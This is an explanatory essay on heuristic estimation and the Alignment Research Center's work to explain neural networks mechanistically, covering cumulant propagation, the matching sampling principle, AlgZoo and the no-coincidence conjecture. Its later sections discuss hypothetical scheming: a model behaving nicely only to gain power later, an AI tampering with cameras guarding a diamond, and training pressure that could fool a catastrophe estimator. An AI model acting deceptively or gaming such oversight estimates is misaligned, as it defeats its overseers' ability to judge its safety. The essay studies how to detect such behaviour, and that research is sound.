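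Linearity and respect for proofs together imply that if we prove two quantities equal, we can make their estimates equal by giving the estimator the proof. This would partly solve the problem of vocabulary. For example, two equivalent definitions of a prime gave different chances, 4 and 8 percent, that a number near a million is prime. Given a proof that the definitions are equivalent, the estimator would have to give the same estimate for both, though linearity and respect for proofs don't determine what that estimate is.

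Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they did not think the properties would guarantee sensible estimates. They also wanted the estimator to accept arguments mathematicians find convincing, but not spurious ones. Since nobody has defined a spurious argument, they proposed testing estimators on quantities for which a large revision would astonish experts, such as the number of twin primes. Once the estimator has the standard argument, no further argument should change its estimate much. They planned to keep many test cases private so that nobody could build the answers into an estimator.

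### Two gates with a shared input

They suggested starting with Boolean circuits, which combine inputs of 0 or 1 using gates such as AND, OR and XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1). The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. In their example, a circuit with three inputs ends in two AND gates that feed an XOR gate. We can build a circuit that behaves this way as follows:

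P = (x XOR z) AND (x OR y)

Q = (x XOR z) AND (y OR z)

output = P XOR Q

Suppose we treat the inputs to every gate as independent. An XOR of two random inputs is 1 half the time and an OR three-quarters of the time, so P and Q are each 1 with probability 3/8. The estimate for the output is then (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. But across all eight combinations of inputs, the output is 1 only when x alone or z alone is 1, so the true probability is 2/8.

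The figure of 3/8 is correct for both P and Q, but treating them as independent is a mistake because they share the input "x XOR z". They are both 1 in 2/8 of cases, not the 9/64 that independence would imply. Given an argument that accounts for the shared input, an estimator could correct its answer to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2(2/8) = 2/8.

For a circuit this small, we can try every input, and for larger ones we can sample. But sampling is hopeless for very rare outputs. It would take about 2^256 samples to distinguish a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512. A heuristic argument can do this quickly for many circuits.

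### Cumulant propagation

Christiano and colleagues also proposed cumulant propagation, a general way to include such relations. They described it for circuits that add and multiply numbers, with independent Gaussian inputs.

The simplest version tracks only the mean of each value in the circuit. If an input z has mean 0, it estimates the mean of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, although the mean of z² is 1 for a standard Gaussian. A better version also tracks covariances, where Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. For a product of three quantities we need one more term:

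E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X,Y)E[Z] + Cov(X,Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y,Z)E[X] + κ(X,Y,Z).

The last term is a third-order cumulant, which measures the part of the three-way relation that the means and covariances leave out. Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants, and larger groups of quantities have higher-order ones. The program works through the circuit gate by gate, calculating the cumulants of each new value from the cumulants of earlier values. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the program treats all others as zero. Treating them as zero extends the presumption of independence from pairs of quantities to larger groups.

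Cumulant propagation has all the properties on the list except respect for proofs. It can estimate that a square is negative on average, or that a probability lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose coin B always shows the opposite face from coin A, and coin C always shows the opposite face from B. Let each be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so that each has mean 1/2 and Cov(A,B) = Cov(B,C) = −1/4. If the argument lists these two covariances but not Cov(A,C), the estimated probability of three heads is

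1/8 − 1/8 − 1/8 + 0 = −1/8.

The true probability is 0, because A and B never match. The program left out the covariance between A and C, which is 1/4 because they always match. Including it would add 1/8 and correct the estimate.

We could replace every negative estimate with zero, but this discards the information behind the estimate, and a simple version violates linearity. Maximum entropy works better here. It fills in the missing covariance as Cov(A,B) × Cov(B,C) / Var(B), where Var(B) is the variance of B, and this gives exactly 1/4. But the same fault occurs with higher-order cumulants, and in some of those cases no maximum entropy distribution exists. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to fix these cases without making the program exponentially slower.

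### Why sampling is not an explanation

A program that runs a circuit on random inputs and averages the results is also a heuristic estimator under the 2022 definition. Christiano and colleagues agreed that sampling can be more convincing than a heuristic argument, because it can't go wrong by overlooking a relation. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 on nearly all inputs, but the samples don't show why. If someone scrambled the circuit beyond understanding without changing its outputs, sampling would give the same answer, whereas a short proof that the output is always 1 would have to reveal the circuit's structure.

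They therefore distinguished between inductive estimates, which start from observed outputs and infer that something about the circuit produces them, and deductive estimates, which work forward from the circuit's definition to its outputs.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference between sampling and deductive estimation with the share of numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers at random and find that 530 do. Sampling puts the share at 53 percent, because it assumes that the other numbers are similar. A deductive estimator given no reason to favor even or odd counts starts at 50 percent and corrects only for the 1,000 checked numbers, which gives 50.000003 percent. Both methods use the same random sample, but only sampling uses it to draw conclusions about the unchecked numbers.

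If the true share were 53 percent, the deductive estimate would be much worse. ARC answers that there would then be some reason for the excess, and that the estimator should change its estimate when given that reason. Whether this is a strength or a weakness depends on whether people or programs can find such reasons.

### Counting surprise

A deductive argument can still be a poor explanation. We can prove that a circuit with n inputs always outputs 1 by checking all 2^n cases, but then we are left wondering why every case worked out. Christiano and colleagues suggested judging an argument π for a fact φ by adding the surprise that remains to the length of the argument:

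−log₂ G(φ | π) + |π|.

A lower total means a better explanation. If the argument gives φ a probability of 1/8, 3 bits of surprise remain. They considered length a crude measure, because not every step in an argument is a coincidence. Salmon measured how mixed a class is, without penalizing long explanations.

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* replaced length with the number of choices in the explanation that work out for no apparent reason. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. A final OR gate combines the circuit's two halves, which use the same inputs. The gates look random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

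| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to about 0.42 bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe and reduces the total surprise by only slightly more than that. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it implies that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs. One half is therefore always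 TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and the remaining surprise is zero.

This explanation is a proof, but the best explanation of a circuit need not be one. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, we would not expect to do better than treating the output as random. The method also suggests that a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total. The totals depend on which patterns we count as simple choices, much as Solomonoff's probabilities depend on the choice of universal computer.

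### Valid arguments that mislead

Christiano and colleagues did not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they thought that even an ideal estimator would fail this requirement. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. The estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise it to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has moved the estimate further from the truth.

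Someone who chooses which arguments the estimator receives can cause much larger errors. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so the total is 0. The estimator counts each term as 0 until it is given a proof of the term's value. If someone supplies proofs only for the terms equal to 2, the estimate rises to 200.

Letting an opponent reply doesn't solve the problem. If two debaters take turns, one presenting terms equal to 2 and the other terms equal to −1, the estimate is 100 after each has had 100 turns. The second debater can eventually correct this estimate by presenting the remaining terms. But Christiano and colleagues describe an infinite sum for which the corresponding debate pushes the estimate up without limit, although the true sum is finite. They also describe a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but selected arguments can make its estimate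 move back and forth between those values forever.

To guard against this, a reasoner would have to consider how someone selected the arguments as well as what the arguments prove, and a heuristic estimator has no information about the selection. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem was probably limited to badly behaved quantities such as these sums, but acknowledged that it would call the entire project into question if it affected arbitrary quantities.

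### Errors that nobody could predict

The 2024 paper proposed a further requirement, the principle of unpredictable errors. If a reasoner can predict that the next argument will raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. In the example of the square roots, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5. The estimator should therefore also give 90.5 as its best guess of what it will estimate after the second proof. In general, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

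G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Christiano and colleagues found two difficulties with this formula. An estimator might satisfy it by detecting questions about its own estimates and treating them as a special case, in which case satisfying the formula would show nothing about its other answers. The formula is also little help in building an estimator, because even its simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code.

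They therefore tried a condition that replaces the outer estimate with an average over a chosen collection of similar problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X, meaning some easily calculated number that might help to predict Y, if

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) X] = 0.

If this average were not zero, we could improve the estimates by adding a multiple of X to each one. For example, suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard Gaussians, and the estimator returns 3b. Its error is 2a, which averages to zero. But the average of 2a × a is 2, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to a. Adding 2a to the estimate would make it exact.

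Christiano and colleagues tested the condition on two problems. The first was to estimate the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables. They proved that computing an accurate linear combination of some simple predictors is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and conjectured that no accurate estimator is practical to compute.

The second problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which for a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. The predictors were three rough estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), these estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5, and the true permanent is 10. A natural way to combine them is to multiply the first two and divide by the third, which gives 10.08, but this combination does not meet the accuracy condition.

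Linear regression does meet this condition. For two-by-two matrices with independent standard Gaussian entries, it gives 0.8 times the sum of the row and column estimates, minus 0.4 times the whole-matrix estimate. For the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), the estimate is −5, although a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. The condition therefore rules out a sensible estimator while allowing one that gives impossible answers. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and they left open how to formalize the principle.

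### A different goal

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an estimator for Boolean circuits that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs. However, an estimator can have both properties and still produce unreasonable estimates.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a different goal, which was to at least match the accuracy of sampling. ARC acknowledges in *Competing with sampling* that it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. Under the new benchmark, an estimator that has about as much computing time as 1,000 runs of a network should have a squared error no larger than we would expect from averaging 1,000 random runs. ARC conjectures that this is always possible and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. The estimator may still use an argument about the network's structure,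 but that argument could simply state the answer, so ARC requires the same argument to work, on average, for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a newer term that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses for "deductive" and still has not formally defined. In 2026, ARC again centered its research on matching sampling, and *Returning to ARC* described the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of networks and using them to predict behavior. None of these accounts reports an estimator with all six properties from 2022.

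The new goal is easier to test, because anyone can compare an estimator's errors with those of sampling. It also requires estimates to be close to the truth, which nothing on the 2022 list did. But it requires good accuracy only on average, so an estimator could meet it and still occasionally give a negative probability.

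## What have heuristic methods achieved on neural networks?

The strongest results so far are for untrained networks. On wide networks with random weights, ARC's methods estimate the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of compute, and its researchers have proved that this advantage grows with width for certain networks. On trained networks, the methods have matched sampling only on models with a few dozen weights, and only after people worked out by hand how each model works.

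### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has aimed to match the accuracy of sampling. If we average N random runs of a network, the expected squared error is the variance of a single run divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so this error is ε² times the variance.

The matching sampling principle, as the Alignment Research Center states it, is that every network architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π, at most a constant number of times as long as the weights themselves. For every ε above zero, they meet three conditions:

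- G takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- On average over random questions c about the network, G's squared error is no larger than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)], where x is a random input.
- G is mechanistic.

ARC believes this because a gap between an estimate and the truth must come from either structure or chance. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the gap. If the gap arises because some gates share inputs, the explanation can include that fact. The gap could also arise by chance, if only ten inputs affect the output and it happens to be 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can try every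 combination. If the estimator had time for only 512 combinations, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC doesn't expect to beat sampling in every case.

ARC expects larger gains when a network has a lot of structure. For example, if a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this directly, but only about 3 million to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions.

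The principle is only that an explanation exists. ARC therefore has a second version about finding one, in which a program observes a network's training and produces the explanation in about the time that training takes.

### Networks with random weights

ARC first tried the idea on simpler problems, such as estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then applied it to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layered networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Each network has L hidden layers of n neurons. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the weights of one such network and must estimate each output's average over random inputs.

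It uses cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues had proposed for arithmetic circuits:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. Each neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights. An exact rule gives the cumulants of these sums.
3. The activation function then changes each sum, for example by turning negative values into zero. The algorithm replaces this function with the first few terms of a series of polynomials, and uses them to estimate the new cumulants.
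4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the estimated mean of each output.

In the first hidden layer, for example, each sum has mean 0 and variance about 2. Setting negative values to zero raises the mean to about 0.56, and the second layer's sums depend on these means. The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. With K = 1 the algorithm tracks means, with K = 2 it adds covariances, and so on.

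This method fails when applied directly because it drops higher powers of covariances. This is safe for two different neurons, because their covariance is typically about 1/√n and its higher powers are tiny in a wide network. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate calculation for terms that involve the same neuron more than once. For odd K, they also track one extra number, such as the sum of the variances when K = 1. When they removed these two corrections, the error stopped falling with width.

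With the corrections, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, so doubling the width divides it by about 8 when K = 3. The main theorem is that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling needs time of order n²/ε², so the speed-up is a factor of the width. The speed-up comes from storing the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form, which doesn't change the answer. Without the compression, the algorithm only matches sampling. The theorem applies when we want at least the accuracy that sampling reaches with about n² runs. It bounds the error averaged over random weights, so the error for an individual network could be much larger.

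The experiments used ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments. At width 256, Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with the average of about 17 billion random runs. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. For networks with eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Sampling that spreads the inputs out evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

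These comparisons count operations, not running time. In the current code, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, so the practical advantage is smaller. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this.

### Rare events and training

Sampling is weakest when an event is rare. To test this case, Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function in a network with four hidden layers so that it gave 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the probability that this input was above 3. With K = 3, their algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 random runs.

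When the probability is below about 1 in 5,700, that many runs give a worse estimate than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30 percent at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative that Wu and colleagues tried until the probability fell to around 1 in 57 million. This may be the paper's most useful result for ARC, which worries most about failures that testing would probably miss.

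Heuristic methods have done less well on trained networks. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had earlier tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models. Some methods searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrected for the search. These did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values, and both kinds did better than plain sampling.

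Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can also use them to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimizing the estimated error instead of the error on sample inputs. This worked, but ordinary training did slightly better with a similar amount of computation, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

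### Deeper networks

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, divided by the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L/n is the ratio of depth to width. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

In May 2026 ARC announced a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, conceding that its own methods break down as depth grows. AIcrowd ran the contest and let entrants use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of operations. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons,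 lowering the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, to make cumulant methods more competitive.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a digest of the entrants' reports, describes one attempt to improve a cumulant method at 32 layers. A team added a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants to the K = 3 method. This cut its squared error by 77 percent, but the error was still about eight times that of a sampling method with carefully spaced inputs. Tracking the fourth-order cumulants in full would have taken about 200 times as much computation as the team's method and been less accurate. *Everything we tried* (504aldo) reports that a K = 3 cumulant method ranked about tenth in the second phase while submissions were still open.

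The first phase is evidence against ARC's expectation that the best algorithms for this problem avoid sampling entirely. It is weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a competitive mechanistic method exist.

### Trained networks

A 2024 project shows why one might prefer heuristic arguments to proofs for neural networks. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Transformers are the type of network used in language models. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. The researchers worked out how the models operated and used this to write much shorter proofs, but these guaranteed a lower accuracy.

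Much of the loss came from small, unstructured errors. A trained model follows the procedure in the explanation only approximately, and a proof has to allow for all its deviations being in the same direction. If 100 deviations can each move an output up or down by 0.01, the proof has to allow for a total of 1. A heuristic argument can presume that the deviations are independent, which typically gives a total of about 0.1. This estimate will be wrong if training has made the deviations tend in the same direction.

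Training can undermine cumulant propagation in a similar way. In a wide random network, the higher-order cumulants are usually small, so leaving them out causes little error. The Alignment Research Center does not expect this to hold once someone can choose the weights, because the largest cumulants may then be of high order. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

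ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, for testing such methods. ARC has spent the most time on models that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Result of ARC's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Fully understood; far cheaper than sampling |
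| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood; roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly understood; no competitive estimate |

The smallest model compares two scores. In each of a few input regions, the difference between the scores is a weighted difference of the two inputs. In most regions, the sizes of the two weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights agree to within about 1 part in 2,000, so the model can go wrong only when the inputs are nearly equal. A handful of calculations then gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate this rate.

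The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so going through them one by one doesn't work for larger models. For the 432-parameter model, ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable function. One neuron holds roughly the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. A few others combine such maxima with the latest number. ARC could explain 5 of the 16 neurons this way, but most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the small errors in each description add up. These partial explanations did not give ARC a good estimate of how often the model is right.

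ARC has challenged others to match sampling on this model. An estimate for a single model could be close by luck, so ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many versions of the model, each with noise added to its weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described the target as surprisingly difficult.

The same month, in a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. This seems to conflict with ARC's account of the two smallest models. He was probably applying a stricter standard, since he also wrote that ARC wants methods that scale to the largest networks, and nobody could repeat the analysis of the 10-parameter model on a network that large.

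Another commenter claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private. The reported figure matches a sampling estimate to all six digits. An ordinary sampling estimate would differ slightly from the exact value, so the two figures may well come from the same samples.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to be given information about structure. He added that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag."

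### Does every surprising behavior have an explanation?

ARC's hopes for trained networks depend on the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that every sufficiently surprising regularity in a formal system has an explanation. In 2023 ARC formulated a precise version for reversible circuits, called the computational no-coincidence conjecture. A reversible circuit turns each string of bits into a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output.

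A reversible circuit on 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance that there are none is about 1 in 10^445, so if a circuit has none, it is hard to believe that this is an accident.

The general version uses 3n bits and n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an efficient program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and either accepts or rejects, such that:

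- for every circuit with no such case, some fairly short advice makes the program accept;
- for at least 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice does not have to be a proof, because the program may also accept some circuits that do have such cases, as long as these wrongly accepted circuits are rare among random ones. If the program had to reject all circuits with such cases, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

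To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that any efficient program meeting the first condition violates the second. Some circuits would then have the property for no reason that short advice could convey. Building a circuit with the property and scrambling it to hide the reason would not be enough, because the advice could include the key for unscrambling it. A full refutation would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient program could check for the property without any advice, and the conjecture would be true. Until someone proves that P ≠ NP, any refutation will have to rest on an unproved assumption.

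In 2025 John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed a version of the no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. To call a network's behavior a coincidence, we need to know what a random network would do, and the calculation for circuits treats the outputs for different inputs as independent. They showed that the outputs of a wide random network are nearly independent only if its activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero on Gaussian inputs. The common ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, fails this test but passes after a suitable constant is subtracted.

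Even if the conjecture is true, the explanation of a trained network may be impossible to find in its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer learns only the program's output for each input. ARC therefore plans to observe training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist, but in *Returning to ARC* he gives better than even odds that finding them is much harder than training the network.

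## Is a neural network an easier subject than the everyday world?

The older systems had to deal with a world that nobody could describe in full. A programmer could list many exceptions to a rule and still miss one, such as a leak in the boat or the arrival of a tow truck. A neural network is a file of numbers, which together with the input fully determines the output. This is the best reason to think that ARC could succeed where Carnap and McCarthy did not. ARC's researchers don't make the comparison in these terms, but they and their critics have discussed many of the same difficulties since 2024.

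### Choosing a vocabulary

The Halpern-Koller theorem implies that a method that concludes more than logic entails needs extra information, which Carnap's users supplied through their choice of predicates. A network comes with a description, so two people who open the same file find the same layers and neurons, and neither has to decide whether to divide the colors into two kinds or three. There is also a reason to treat the neurons as basic units. Functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately, so blending two neurons before applying the function would change what the network computes. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, has noted that such functions often single out the neurons in this way.

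Other parts of a network have no natural units. The layers of a language model pass information along in a shared list of numbers. We can often rewrite this list in other coordinates, and adjust the weights to match, without changing any output. But this can change the estimate we get from the presumption of independence. Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1 at random, independently of each other. We could store their sum s and their difference d instead, and lose no information. One of s and d is always 0, so s²d² is always 0. If we presume that s and d are independent, we estimate the average of s²d² as 2 × 2 = 4. If we start from a and b, we can write s²d² as (a² − b²)² and get the right answer, 0, because a² and b² are always 1.

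An argument that includes the relation between s and d would correct the estimate. We have an advantage over Carnap here, because the average output of a network on a stated distribution of inputs has one true value. A poor choice of quantities therefore leads to an error that we may be able to detect, whereas two people using Carnap's methods could give the next ball different probabilities of being red without either making a mistake. We still have to choose which relations to track, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

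The distribution of inputs is also a choice. The Alignment Research Center accepts that nobody can work out from the weights how often people ask for homework help, so it plans to learn such facts from samples. Suppose each input is one number from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the network outputs 1 when its input is above 2 and 0 otherwise. If the true mean is 0, the network's average output is 2.3 percent. With 100 samples, averaging the outputs typically gives an error of about 1.5 percentage points. Estimating the mean from the samples and calculating the average output from that estimate reduces the error to about 0.5 percentage points.

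The calculation does better because it assumes a Gaussian. A uniform distribution with the same mean and variance has no values above 1.73, so the correct average would be 0, but the calculation would still give about 2.3 percent. ARC therefore needs some starting opinion about which distributions are likely, as the owner of the cube factory did.

Someone also has to decide what to ask about the network. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that no fact about a model's computation can settle whether it does what people want. To judge whether an employee followed a manager's wishes, we need to know what the manager was trying to achieve, whether the manager was mistaken, and how the result affected others. ARC replied that it is working first on questions with an exact meaning, such as how often a program gives a certain output. It hopes to later define things like "the diamond is in the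 vault" as the causes of patterns in what we observe, but it conceded that this idea is far from complete.

The language we ask questions in also affects which results seem surprising. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1 percent chance, about 10 should happen by luck. ARC expects to find a reason only when such coincidences are much more common than that. The number of bits a question takes depends on the language, so vocabulary is a problem here too, though less of one for coincidences as extreme as those in ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits.

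### Facts about the world inside the weights

McCarthy could never be sure that he had listed every relevant fact, whereas ARC can be sure of this for the inside of a network. But a network trained on text has absorbed facts from outside it. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thought the project would probably fail on these facts, and explained why in a series of posts that ARC itself recommends.

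If we type "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it continues with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and everything that led up to it, which nobody could recover from the weights. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to take the connection between the two names as given. Matolcsi called such facts empirical regularities. Once we accept some of them without explanation, we need a reason not to accept "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to" in the same way. That claim fits all the tests, but it leaves open whether the model behaves nicely only because doing so will help it gain power later.

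Rewarding deeper explanations has a different drawback. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. Gravity explains both, but a search for explanations could use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the facts about deception. In 2025 ARC answered that an explanation needs to cover only what the model itself has learned. Matolcsi doubted that this had a clear meaning, and thought it was especially hard to apply to the tiny networks ARC was studying, which find the second largest number in a list.

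A model's success can also depend on things outside it. An explanation of that success has to include why the Python interpreter works if the model runs Python code, and something about how people behave if it deals with people. We normally explain what people do by their goals. For example, we expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. But if we allow this kind of explanation everywhere, we could explain why a vault's cameras show a diamond by saying that a competent AI has the goal of making them show one. This explanation would be true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

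ARC also considered working backward from a catastrophe detector, a slow but reliable program that classifies actions as catastrophic or not. The search would then only have to find an explanation for why the detector so rarely flags an action. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out method for tracing the detector's outputs back to the relevant parts of the model.

One defender of the plan replied that the same objection would seem to rule out training neural networks at all. Nobody has to specify that a network should memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack" but derive the fall of an apple from something more general. Gradient descent settles this by reducing the network's error, and a suitable score for explanations might do the same. A skeptic answered that training only has to use a network's capacity in whatever way improves its predictions. But the search for explanations would have to account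 for scheming even when scheming doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on countless other things that don't affect it either.

Another ARC researcher thought the work was best justified by a more modest goal, a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi replied that even this framework would require an answer to the problem of empirical regularities. After talking to colleagues, the researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. But the researcher did not think the problem was harder than the rest of the project, and expected it to become easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

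By 2026 ARC had taken a bolder position. A researcher who had returned to the organization wrote that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to take as given only facts about where the inputs come from. In 2025 it might have treated "a queen is worth nine pawns" as an unexplained regularity. It now wants to calculate, more accurately than by playing out games, how much less likely a chess model is to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen. Unimportant details no longer take up space in the explanation, because the estimator can handle them by computing for longer.

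On this view, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can prefer simple facts, and does not need a sharp line between facts it accepts and facts it explains. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, because a tiny part of the model can represent it. But "model M always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as M itself, so ARC would look for simpler facts from which it could derive M's behavior. ARC also gives a reason to trust the data more than the model. Training has shaped the weights to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, but nothing has shaped ordinary requests for homework help in that way, unless someone has planted misleading data.

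This is a much better answer than ARC had in 2025, but it depends on what a description of the data may mention. If the description may refer to M, then "M behaves nicely on every input" is a short statement, because we already have M. ARC would have to rule out such references, which seems reasonable for text that people wrote before M existed. It is harder to justify once M is in use, because M's inputs then include replies to its own messages and the output of programs it wrote. ARC has spent little time on real data and intends to test these ideas after it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

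### Arguments that pull in different directions

Default logic allowed two extensions for Nixon and two outcomes for the Yale shooting, and had no way to choose between them. More reasoning about Quakers and Republicans would not have revealed what Nixon believed. A heuristic estimator can take account of opposing arguments by adjusting a number. More computation can also settle any disagreement about a network with finitely many inputs, since we could in principle run the network on every input.

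But as we saw, someone can mislead an estimator by choosing which valid arguments it receives. Training could have a similar effect, even though ARC's plan involves no opponent who picks the arguments. ARC ultimately wants to train a model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. Suppose that 1,000 candidate models all fail 1 percent of the time, and that the estimates have random errors of about 0.2 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be around 0.35 percent, so whoever picks that model will think it is nearly three times as safe as it is. Sampling can lead to the same mistake, but a fresh sample would probably expose it. A deterministic estimator given the same weights and explanation would return 0.35 percent again.

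ARC recognizes that its estimator has to withstand this kind of pressure. Mike Winer describes the aim as breaking a network into pieces that can't conspire. It is not enough for each piece to be simple, because many neurons together might be deceptive even though no single neuron can be. ARC also tries to build its estimates from terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated. This is a sensible safeguard for a random network, but in a network that training has pushed toward low estimates, the errors might well stop being independent, and the presumption of independence would then hide the problem.

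### Checking the answer

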